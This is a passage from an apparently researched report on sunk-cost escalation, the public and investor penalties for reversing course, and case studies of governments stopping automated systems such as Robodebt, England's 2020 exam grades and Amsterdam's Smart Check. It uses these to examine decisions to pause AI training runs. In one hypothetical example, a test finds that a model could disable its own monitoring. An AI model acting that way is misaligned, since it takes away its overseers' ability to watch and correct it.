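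People who persist seem to earn trust. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told 429 Americans about a chief executive whose product was 90% complete when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated executives who finished the product about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence than those who cut their losses. Ratings of ability differed much less. In a second experiment, 602 people decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had supposedly faced the same choice, and they sent 29% more to partners who had persisted.

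This trust had some basis. In a third experiment, people who had chosen to persist returned 15% more of the money that others entrusted to them. Observers may therefore be treating persistence as a sign of character and paying less attention to whether finishing the product makes sense. A chief executive who stops a bad project could lose trust even among people who consider the decision logical.

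It is less clear that people escalate to win this trust. In the third experiment, participants were no more likely to persist when they believed others could see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's expectations so thoroughly that an audience makes no difference. However, a preprint, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, reports that participants persisted more when they thought a partner could see their decision, although the researchers had not predicted this.

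A decision maker's role can also discourage withdrawal, even when there is no past investment to defend. Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* describes a role-playing exercise in which 57 groups acted as managers of a company selling a dangerous drug. None would take it off the market, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. Yet 97% of people who answered a questionnaire about that decision called it irresponsible. Armstrong blamed the pressures of the managerial role, and considered them strong enough to justify trying to change how participants understood that role.

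### Elected politicians

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) found in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* that politicians were more willing than citizens to persist with a programme after sunk costs, even though politicians have advisers and regularly review public programmes. The researchers asked 382 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and 4,415 citizens, to consider a government that had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and recovered less than it expected. Officials wanted another $100 million to extend the programme for a year.

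According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 84% of the politicians and 71% of the citizens voted for the extension. The gap appeared in all three countries, though it was small in Israel, where 90% of politicians and 84% of citizens voted for it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of a sunk cost fallacy than those numbers make it seem. The officials in the story predicted that the extension would recover both the new $100 million and the entire earlier shortfall. Anyone who believed them had a good reason to vote yes, and the politicians may have trusted official forecasts more than the citizens did. Every version of the story included a shortfall, so the experiment cannot show how people would have voted without one. Politicians' support was also no higher with a $200 million shortfall (81%) than with a $50 million one (86%), and the difference could be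 due to chance.

Sheffer and colleagues also tested electoral pressure. In some versions, the vote came a month before an election and reporters were asking how the politician would vote. If politicians escalate mainly to protect their public image, this pressure should have increased their support. Support was 81% with the pressure and 86% without it, a difference that could again be due to chance. This was a weak test, however, because the programme was hypothetical and somebody else had started it, so cancelling it would not require politicians to admit a mistake of their own.

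Real cases put more of a politician's reputation at risk. Sheffer and Loewen gave an example in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018). In 2017 President Trump reportedly told Republican senators that they would look like "dopes" if they failed to repeal Obamacare after years of promising to. Sheffer and Loewen treat this as sunk cost reasoning, but Trump was talking about how the senators would look.

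Organisations may also continue a failing project because doing so suits the people in charge. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, makes this argument about Concorde. Britain and France kept funding the supersonic airliner even though the British government privately considered it a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles made it hard for either government to withdraw, and politicians and officials had their own reasons to continue. On this account, teaching ministers about sunk costs would have achieved little.

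### When carrying on is right

It can be reasonable to continue a disappointing project in order to learn more before deciding, to gain the lessons of a finished project, or to maintain a reputation for keeping commitments. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* notes that observers cannot identify a sunk cost effect from the decision alone; they also need to know the reasons for it.

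Past spending can provide evidence about the future. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes McAfee and colleagues (2007), who argue that a larger past investment usually means that success is closer. They also point out that when a project is unfinished after a given amount of spending, investors can learn something about how much more it will need. If the developer has spent $400 million on schedule, its estimate that it needs another $100 million becomes more believable. If the original budget was $300 million, the overrun makes that estimate less believable. In either case, the past spending helps the developer estimate what comes next, but recovering that money is not a reason to continue.

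Uncertainty can also justify spending a little more before deciding, because keeping the choice open has what economists call option value. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being worth $150 million and a 70% chance of being worth $60 million. On average it is worth $87 million, so spending $100 million to finish it would lose $13 million. But suppose the first $10 million of further training would reveal the model's value. The developer could then stop if the model is worth $60 million, and spend the other $90 million if it is worth $150 million, gaining $60 million. After subtracting the first $10 million, the expected gain is 0.3 × 60 − 10, or $8 million, which is better than stopping at once.

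This reasoning holds only if the developer would stop after bad news. If it would finish anyway, the extra test can't change the decision, and the expected result is again a loss of $13 million. An executive who asks for one more round of training should therefore be able to say beforehand which result would end the run. The reasoning also fails if the extra training would itself create a serious danger.

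By finishing the run, the developer may also learn something it could not learn from a partial run, such as whether a new training method works at full scale. The developer should add the value of that knowledge to the model's worth. If the model is otherwise worth $60 million, the knowledge would need to be worth more than $40 million to justify finishing.

Preserving a reputation for follow-through justifies continuing only if it is worth more than the same $40 million. Suppliers may offer worse terms to a company that abandons projects, and talented staff may avoid it. Results from Dorison and colleagues suggest that such losses could be real. But the calculation should include only losses to the company or to society. If stopping would harm only the chief executive's reputation, that harm explains why the run continues but doesn't justify continuing it.

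### What makes people more willing to stop

Knowing about sunk costs does not seem to make people much better at ignoring them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, could return neither, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. About a third still chose the $100 trip. The proportion was almost the same for economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester and psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

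*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Two methods that reduced commitment were setting minimum targets beforehand, with a change of course if the project missed them, and judging people on how they made decisions rather than on the results. Both address self-justification. A missed target gives the decision maker a reason to stop that does not depend on anyone's pride. Judging the process allows someone to cancel a project without admitting a mistake, because the original decision may have been sensible given what people knew then.

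A board could apply both ideas to a training run. Before the run begins, it could record the lowest test results and the highest remaining cost at which it would continue. It could then assess the chief executive on whether she obtained the results promptly, considered the case for stopping and reported honestly, whatever the model eventually earned. But people may learn to satisfy such rules only on paper. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a bank that tried to stop loan officers from clinging to bad loans. Some officers found ways around the new system, although it seems to have improved results overall.

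Dorison and colleagues argue from their experiments that if observers distrust people who change course, training decision makers will not remove that penalty. They say organisations also need to give visible credit to managers who stop a project after weighing its future costs and benefits.

### How very large projects end

Some projects do end after enormous spending. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues studied 30 infrastructure megaprojects, most costing more than $1 billion, that their sponsors abandoned during construction. Eighteen were nuclear power projects and six were oil and gas projects. The researchers used news reports, official documents and industry publications to identify six causes of termination: social or political opposition, environmental problems, financial distress, regulation, events beyond anyone's control, and technology.

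Social or political opposition was the main reason the project ended in 17 of the 30 cases, followed by financial distress in 11. Projects rarely ended for one reason alone. They usually ended gradually, as poor results got worse until the sponsors could no longer ignore them. At the V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina, for example, delays to parts of two reactors added more than $1.2 billion to the cost, a bankruptcy followed, and a proposal to finish just one reactor failed before the project's cancellation in 2017. Other projects ended after a sudden outside event. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the Montalto di Castro plant was never finished.

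Juarez Cornelio and colleagues grouped the endings into four patterns, and governments played a large part in the decision in three. Private sponsors made the final decision only when an event beyond their control, such as an armed attack near the site, forced them to withdraw. In several cases, the people who ended a project had not started it. For instance, President Biden revoked the permit that President Trump had granted for the Keystone XL oil pipeline. This fits the idea that stopping is easier for people with no earlier decision to defend, though Biden also had political and environmental reasons.

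The study includes only projects that ended, so it cannot show whether equally troubled projects that continued had less opposition or better finances. This is an important limit for predicting which projects will stop. The researchers use the term "reverse escalation" for abandoning a project whether or not it was failing, and they do not claim that all 30 projects deserved to end.

### What differs for an AI project

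An AI developer can often salvage more from a cancelled project than the builder of a power plant can. A half-built reactor has few other uses, but the chips in a data centre can train another model or run existing ones for customers. If the $400 million includes chips, whatever the developer could recover by reusing them is not a sunk cost. Data, software and lessons from the run may also be useful in the next one.

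Because chips can be reused, stopping a run can be the right choice even when finishing it looks profitable. If a model would be worth $150 million and costs another $100 million to finish, finishing it appears to gain $50 million. But if the developer could use the same chips during that time to earn an extra $70 million from customers, finishing would leave it $20 million worse off.

Trained models, however, can lose value quickly as competitors release better ones. A developer that pauses a run can save the unfinished model and resume later, but it cannot preserve the model's place in the market. Suppose the $150 million model loses 10% of its value each month it is delayed. After four months it would be worth about $98 million, less than the $100 million needed to finish it, so the developer would have a financial reason to cancel it. That is a future loss, so a developer may reasonably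 count it against a pause.

A pause is therefore easier before training begins, when the developer has spent little on the run and nobody has to explain an unfinished model. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 came at that stage, whereas its summer pause interrupted training already under way. By the time a run has used four-fifths of its budget, the developer may know much more about the model's dangers, but the people in charge also have much more spending to defend.

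## Do voters, investors and users punish a reversal?

Voters punish leaders who change course, but experiments suggest a good explanation can reduce the penalty and occasionally win approval. Some studies of product recalls find investors less forgiving. The evidence concerns military threats, ordinary politics and faulty goods, not halted AI projects. Decision makers may also overestimate the penalty, much as state legislators misjudge how much their constituents value disaster prevention.

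### Backing down from a threat

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) measured it with survey experiments. American adults read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out. In another, he threatens to send troops but does nothing when the invasion continues. The neighbour gets no help in either case, so the comparison isolates the effect of the broken threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions.

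A leader can reduce this penalty by explaining what has changed. In Levendusky and Horowitz's *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), respondents punished a president less when he said he had changed policy because of new information. Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the test in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) with six groups of about 370 people and added the opposite case, a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. The president lost support either way, but he lost more for dropping a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out. Citing new information also helped him more when he dropped a threat, and in that case respondents even rewarded him.

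A chief executive who announces a model and then cancels its release is like the president who drops a threat, since both said they would act and did not. If the results carry over, an unexplained cancellation will look bad, but a new test result could repair much of the damage. The comparison is loose because a broken military threat may affect whether other countries believe the next one, while few people will think that a cancelled chatbot harms their country's reputation.

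The 16-point penalty for inconsistency also depends partly on what people think the leader passed up. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes an experiment in which respondents were told whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When respondents expected success, they thought less of a president who stayed out from the start, which narrowed the gap between him and a president who backed down.

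Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, also objected that Tomz did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. Their own experiments measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. For someone deciding whether to stop an AI project, losing 16 points of approval may be tolerable if continuing could lead to an accident and a loss of 40.

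### Politicians who change position

The penalty also appears in domestic politics. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism*, showed 2,694 people one of six versions of a story about a politician's position on asylum seekers. Politicians who kept the same position after taking office gained in favourability and perceived competence, while those who switched lost on both. Criticism of the switch by voters, journalists or activists did no further damage and improved people's opinion of the politician. Criticism may therefore harm a minister who reverses an AI project less than she expects, though the experiment tested only one round of criticism, not months of it.

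LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022), a summary of the same research, adds that persuasive justifications soften the penalty and that people judge a recent switch more harshly than an old one. Repetition also matters. In *The Way She Moves*, an experiment with 6,957 people in Flanders, respondents thought worse of politicians who changed position often, and on most measures they judged male and female politicians alike. A developer that pauses, resumes and pauses again may face a similar reaction.

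People may care less about consistency when they already have a firm opinion on the policy. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, studied this with international trade agreements. Respondents with strong views on trade reacted little to news that a leader had broken an agreement, and most of the disapproval came from people without strong views. For AI, this suggests that a convinced supporter of a pause will forgive a politician who once promised to speed AI up, and that a good explanation will do little for a customer who wants the product back.

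### Excuses and justifications

Someone who makes an excuse accepts that an outcome was bad but denies full responsibility for it, while someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. A minister who withdraws a benefits system could make the excuse that the supplier hid the system's faults, or justify the withdrawal by saying that claimants will now get correct payments.

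*Avoiding Blame* (McGraw, 1990) tested 12 such explanations for a fictional assemblyman's vote for an unpopular budget bill. Each participant judged three. Explanations that referred to past or future outcomes worked. Responses did not differ significantly by sex, ideology or party. McGraw accepted that showing each person several explanations was not ideal, but obtained the same basic results when each participant saw only one.

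Participants also felt considerably warmer towards the assemblyman than towards the bill he had voted for. Evidently, an official can take an unpopular decision without being disliked as much as the decision itself. But McGraw's assemblyman was defending his vote and had not changed his mind. A minister who reverses her own project has to explain both why she stopped it and why she originally went ahead.

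The experiments by Miller and Reeves suggest that deflecting blame can reduce support, although an excuse is tempting in that situation because it seems to deal with both. Blaming the supplier can also lead people to ask who chose the supplier.

### What happens to share prices after a recall

For companies, the closest evidence comes from product recalls, which researchers examine with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the recall and subtract that from the actual change. Suppose the shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a recall, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3.2%, the extra two-point fall is the "abnormal return", which researchers attribute to the recall. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $1 billion.

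Early studies of product recalls reached conflicting results. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders of American drug and car makers lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, corrected errors in the data and found little sign of significant losses.

Investors may punish companies for acting before anyone forces them to. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied American consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007 and found that companies that responded proactively lost more market value than those that responded passively. They argue that investors read a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses. The comparison is not quite between voluntary and forced recalls,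 because American companies usually agree to a recall before a regulator orders it.

Consumers seem to react differently from shareholders. In *The Hidden Crisis in Product-Harm Crisis Management* (1994), Siomkos and Kurzbard found in experiments that people responded better to a company that recalled a dangerous product voluntarily than to one that denied the problem or waited for an order. The same announcement may therefore please customers and alarm shareholders.

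Recall studies are most useful for predicting what happens when a company withdraws a model that customers already use, because the company can name the fault, count the affected customers and estimate the refunds. When a company pauses training, it has no defective product to refund, but investors also have no recall costs from which to estimate the loss. They have to guess how much future revenue the delay will cost and whether the company is hiding something worse. If Chen and colleagues are right about how investors think, a vague reference to "safety" could do more damage than a specific finding, because investors would have to imagine the size of the problem.

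The effect would also be hard to measure. When a developer belongs to a much larger company, as Google DeepMind does, the effect of one delayed model may be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in the share price. Rivals' announcements, which can also move the price, often come in the same week. And an abnormal return measures what shareholders lost, which is weak evidence of whether the board will blame the chief executive.

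### Public support for slowing AI

Americans broadly favour slowing AI down. The table sets out four polls: Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, and an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

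| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | The pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
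| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI development until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligent AI | 68% in favour, 25% opposed |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quickly, about 25% about right, 8% too slowly |

Support is bipartisan. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats backed the bill. The wording of some polls probably raised support. Verasight, for example, began its question by telling respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, and mentioned no drawbacks.

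Poll questions that mention a cost give mixed results. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from a group that campaigns for such rules, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. In a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

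### Why a popular pause can still hurt the person who orders it

Politicians do not act as though these majorities would protect them. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI development (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None endorsed it, and about half did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to explaining why: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

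Many of the same politicians were much bolder about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI requires. Ocasio-Cortez was leading a House bill for a moratorium on building them, and candidates from both parties supported state-level pauses. A recent Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Data centres may be easier to oppose because voters can see them nearby and associate them with higher electricity bills, and because stopping one doesn't take away anything its neighbours already use.

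A politician can lose votes by ordering a pause that most voters support if its opponents feel more strongly about it. Suppose 100,000 voters divide as Verasight's respondents did, with 67,000 in favour of a pause and 16,000 against. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote to reward a politician who ordered one, she gains 670 votes. If 10% of the opponents would change theirs to punish her, she loses 1,600, for a net loss of 930.

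The reaction is even more lopsided when a company withdraws a popular service, because the people who notice are its users. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still be furious when a favourite chatbot disappears. Users objected loudly when OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model. The polls also mostly ask about AI development in general, and a general slowdown would bind every developer. A chief executive who pauses alone gives customers a reason to try a competitor, and answers to a board on which the 67% have no vote.

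People can agree with a policy and still distrust the person carrying it out. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. If a minister promotes a system for three years and then withdraws it, people may welcome the withdrawal but still ask why she didn't act sooner.

### When the penalty is small

Citing new evidence is the way of reducing the penalty with the best experimental support. It is most useful when the decision maker can say what the evidence is and when it appeared. For example, "Tests last week found that the model could disable its own monitoring" explains why the project looked acceptable in March and unacceptable in April. An official who has known about the problem for a year cannot honestly use this defence, and an inquiry may later find records showing that they knew.

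Reversing early helps because fewer people depend on the system and there are fewer past assurances to contradict. But an early reversal can also come soon after a public promise, and Gooch's research suggests that people dislike recent switches most. A chief executive can avoid this problem by announcing a release date only when she is fairly sure of keeping it, or by saying from the beginning which results would delay the release.

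The reason for stopping also has to be credible to people who lose from the stop. Customers and investors may suspect that "safety" is a cover for a product that did not work. A developer can answer them by publishing the test that prompted the stop or letting an outside evaluator repeat it. McGraw's results suggest that the developer should also say what the stop is meant to achieve, for example by giving a date for the next test and the result that would allow work to resume.

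Finally, a minister or chief executive should give every audience the same account of the decision to stop. If a company tells regulators that a fault is grave but tells shareholders that the delay is routine, each group will soon read what the other was told, and the chief executive will have to defend two contradictory explanations as well as the decision itself.

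## What happened when governments stopped automated and AI systems?

Governments have stopped dozens of automated systems, mostly after putting them into use. The widest survey, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) from the Data Justice Lab research group, identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Some followed rules that people had written, and others used machine learning, in which software works out rules from past examples.

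The researchers found cases by asking experts and campaign groups in each country for examples, then searching news reports, government documents and websites. They did most of this work in 2020, before governments began using chatbots built on large language models. They also examined 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, that apparently came before anyone had used the technology. These stops are the easiest to order because nobody loses a service and there is little spending to defend. Of the other 43 systems, public bodies stopped 3 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after putting them into use.

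Redden and colleagues recorded these reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Cases, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
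| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| A company's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 reasons per case. The most common reason is encouraging, since it suggests that officials often stop a system because it does not work. But it may also be the easiest reason to give, because an agency admits less by saying its software performed poorly than by saying it harmed people.

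The figure for legal action overstates the role of the courts because nine of the 19 cases were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. About ten involved lawsuits or formal complaints. Outside pressure mattered most for the 31 systems already in use. Of these, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage.

The researchers' search method probably makes journalists and campaigners look more important than they were. Campaign groups and news archives are good sources for stops that caused a public argument, but a search that relies on them could easily miss an agency that quietly let a contract expire. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that patterns are hard to establish while most governments publish no register of the systems they use.

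A sample of only stopped systems also cannot show how often any kind of pressure works. Critical media investigations contributed to 24 of the stops. That would be a success rate of 80% if journalists had investigated 30 systems in all, but 10% if they had investigated 240. Finding the actual rate would require a study that also included systems that kept running.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that averaged welfare recipients' yearly income, applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning. Lawyers in the social services department warned in late 2014, before the scheme existed, that averaging might conflict with the law. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the human services minister, Marise Payne, was briefed in January 2015 that new legislation might be needed. According to the royal commission's overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the social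 services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper in February 2015 that raised the same possibility. Within two weeks, the draft cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no legislation.

Cabinet approved a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Once the government had counted on that money, stopping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. Expected savings can discourage a government from stopping a project, much as sunk costs do, because a minister has to announce that the savings are gone.

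The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By January 2017 the media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. Most of the harm came later, since roughly four-fifths of the reviews of welfare recipients took place after that point. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) shows about 220,000 reviews before early 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards.

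Officials kept Robodebt going partly by obtaining reassurance. In 2017 an in-house lawyer in the social services department advised that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case. Officials gave that advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, and misled his office about why the department's earlier advice had said the opposite. The Ombudsman could have helped to end the scheme, but he reported that it raised accurate debts, and ministers cited his report to critics for years.

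Other warnings did not stop the scheme. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes a tax official who, in July 2017, asked the department to "cease and desist" from using his agency's data unless it could give assurances about how it used them. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. According to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), the commission found that Christian Porter, the social services minister in 2017, could have ended the scheme by asking for legal advice.

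Two lawsuits finally forced the government to address the legal question. In the first, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But its lawyers had also suggested asking the solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. In September 2019, he concluded that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case in November and accepted a court declaration to that effect. According to InDaily, Renée Leon testified that some ministers had suggested ending the scheme without a general announcement or repayment.

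The delay made stopping far more expensive. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts and, according to Ng (2025) in *Robogovt*, paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The refunds owed grew with every unlawful debt the government collected, so each year of delay gave the people in charge more reason to fear admitting the mistake.

Years later, investigators formally blamed officials. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible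 evidence. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), it cleared Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018, and attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Both corruption findings were for deception, and nobody was found corrupt for failing to stop the scheme.

### England's exam grades

England reversed its 2020 exam-grading system within four days of publishing the results. The government had cancelled exams that spring because of COVID-19, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, calculated grades with a statistical formula that did not use machine learning. For each school and subject, the formula mainly used the school's recent results and its current students' earlier attainment to estimate how many students should receive each grade. Ofqual then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the students. A strong student at a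 school with a weak record could therefore receive a lower grade than her teachers thought she deserved.

Members of parliament had warned in July that the system might treat disadvantaged students unfairly. On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which largely decide university places, came out lower than teachers had proposed. Scotland had dropped a similar system two days earlier, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, at first ruled out doing the same. After protests, he and Ofqual announced on 17 August that students would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the formula's grade.

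Several things made this reversal easier than ending Robodebt. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and knew at once what their teachers thought of them, whereas Robodebt's victims received separate letters that did not explain how the department had calculated their debts. The government also had very little past investment to defend, because Ofqual had built the formula for a single summer. Most importantly, schools had already submitted the grades that replaced the formula's results.

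The reversal still caused problems. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. Students in other years had to compete with a group whose grades were unusually generous. The reversal may have been right despite these problems, but the government decided under great pressure and with little time to consider alternatives.

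Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new leadership among its officials. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" for the trouble, although ministers had instructed Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Williamson stayed in his post for another year.

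### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check did use machine learning. Amsterdam began developing it in 2019 to identify welfare applications that deserved further investigation, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to examine, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

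As early as March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory group that included benefit recipients, asked the city to drop the project. It argued that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

In its first tests, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city then retrained the model, weighting past cases according to the applicant's nationality and whether the case had merited investigation. This removed most of the difference.

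In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Accounts of its overall performance conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that it flagged more applications than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, it appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The city could not establish in its own evaluation whether the model discriminated.

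Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The project team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later described anticipatory blame avoidance more openly than politicians usually do. He told the city council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with enormous bias, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me about that."

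He had good reason to expect criticism. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal involved an algorithm and led the entire national government to resign in 2021. After that, an alderman who expanded a system with known bias would have struggled to blame anyone else. In the earlier model's terms, his share of the blame for continuing (a) was high. The cost of stopping (C) was low, because the city had spent only about €500,000 of staff time and other resources, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, and nobody depended on the system yet.

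It is harder to say whether he was right. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and perhaps no system could meet that standard. In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of all non-Dutch applicants than of all Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was biased against non-Dutch people. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch applicants and 33.3% of non-Dutch ones, so by that measure it was biased against Dutch people. Lighthouse Reports points out that when groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, reducing one kind of bias tends to increase another.

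The caseworkers would not have passed the test either, since the city had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Ending the pilot nevertheless returned the work to them. Because the model had replaced the old screening during the pilot, the city could not compare how the two methods treated the same applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters that stopping was itself "a decision to go back to the analog process". An alderman would have had to answer for bias in a new algorithm he had approved, but no specific person had approved the caseworkers' bias.

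### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The Edinburgh project was a computer for researchers to train AI models on, not software that made decisions about people. In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced £800 million for an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, at the University of Edinburgh. A Labour government took office in July 2024 and shelved the project within a month, along with £500 million for other AI computing, as the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Nobody claimed that the computer was dangerous or would not work.

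The two parties disagreed about whether there had been anything to cancel. Labour said its predecessors had promised the money without putting it in the budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the science department to underspend that year. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that the science secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee he had cut nothing, since the programme "did not exist". He also said he resented having to apologise for an earlier government's decision.

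The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the computer, but the government still cancelled the project in 2024. This was perhaps because Kyle, the minister who would have had to explain the waste, had not approved the spending. He could present the building as further evidence of his opponents' mismanagement. The university's vice-chancellor lobbied politicians to restore the project's funding, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres.

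In June 2025 DSIT (2025), the science and technology department, confirmed that Edinburgh would get a national supercomputer after all, with £750 million of funding. Villegas (2025), in *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project*, called this a "major U-turn". EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, reported in the news release *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) that construction began a year later, and it expects the service to start in early 2028. The apparent cancellation had become a pause of about ten months, followed by years of building. Kyle's explanation that the original plan had never had any money also made the second reversal easier, because the government could describe the new plan as properly funded without saying that it had been wrong to stop.

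### Recent cancellations

New York City's business chatbot, which used a large language model, also ended after a change of leadership. The city launched it in 2023, and in March 2024 journalists showed that it was giving businesses illegal advice, such as telling employers they could take workers' tips. Mayor Eric Adams kept it online while the city tried to improve it. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it unusable and putting its cost at about half a million dollars. Mamdani could present the closure as a saving, and he had not previously supported the chatbot, so he had no change of position to explain.

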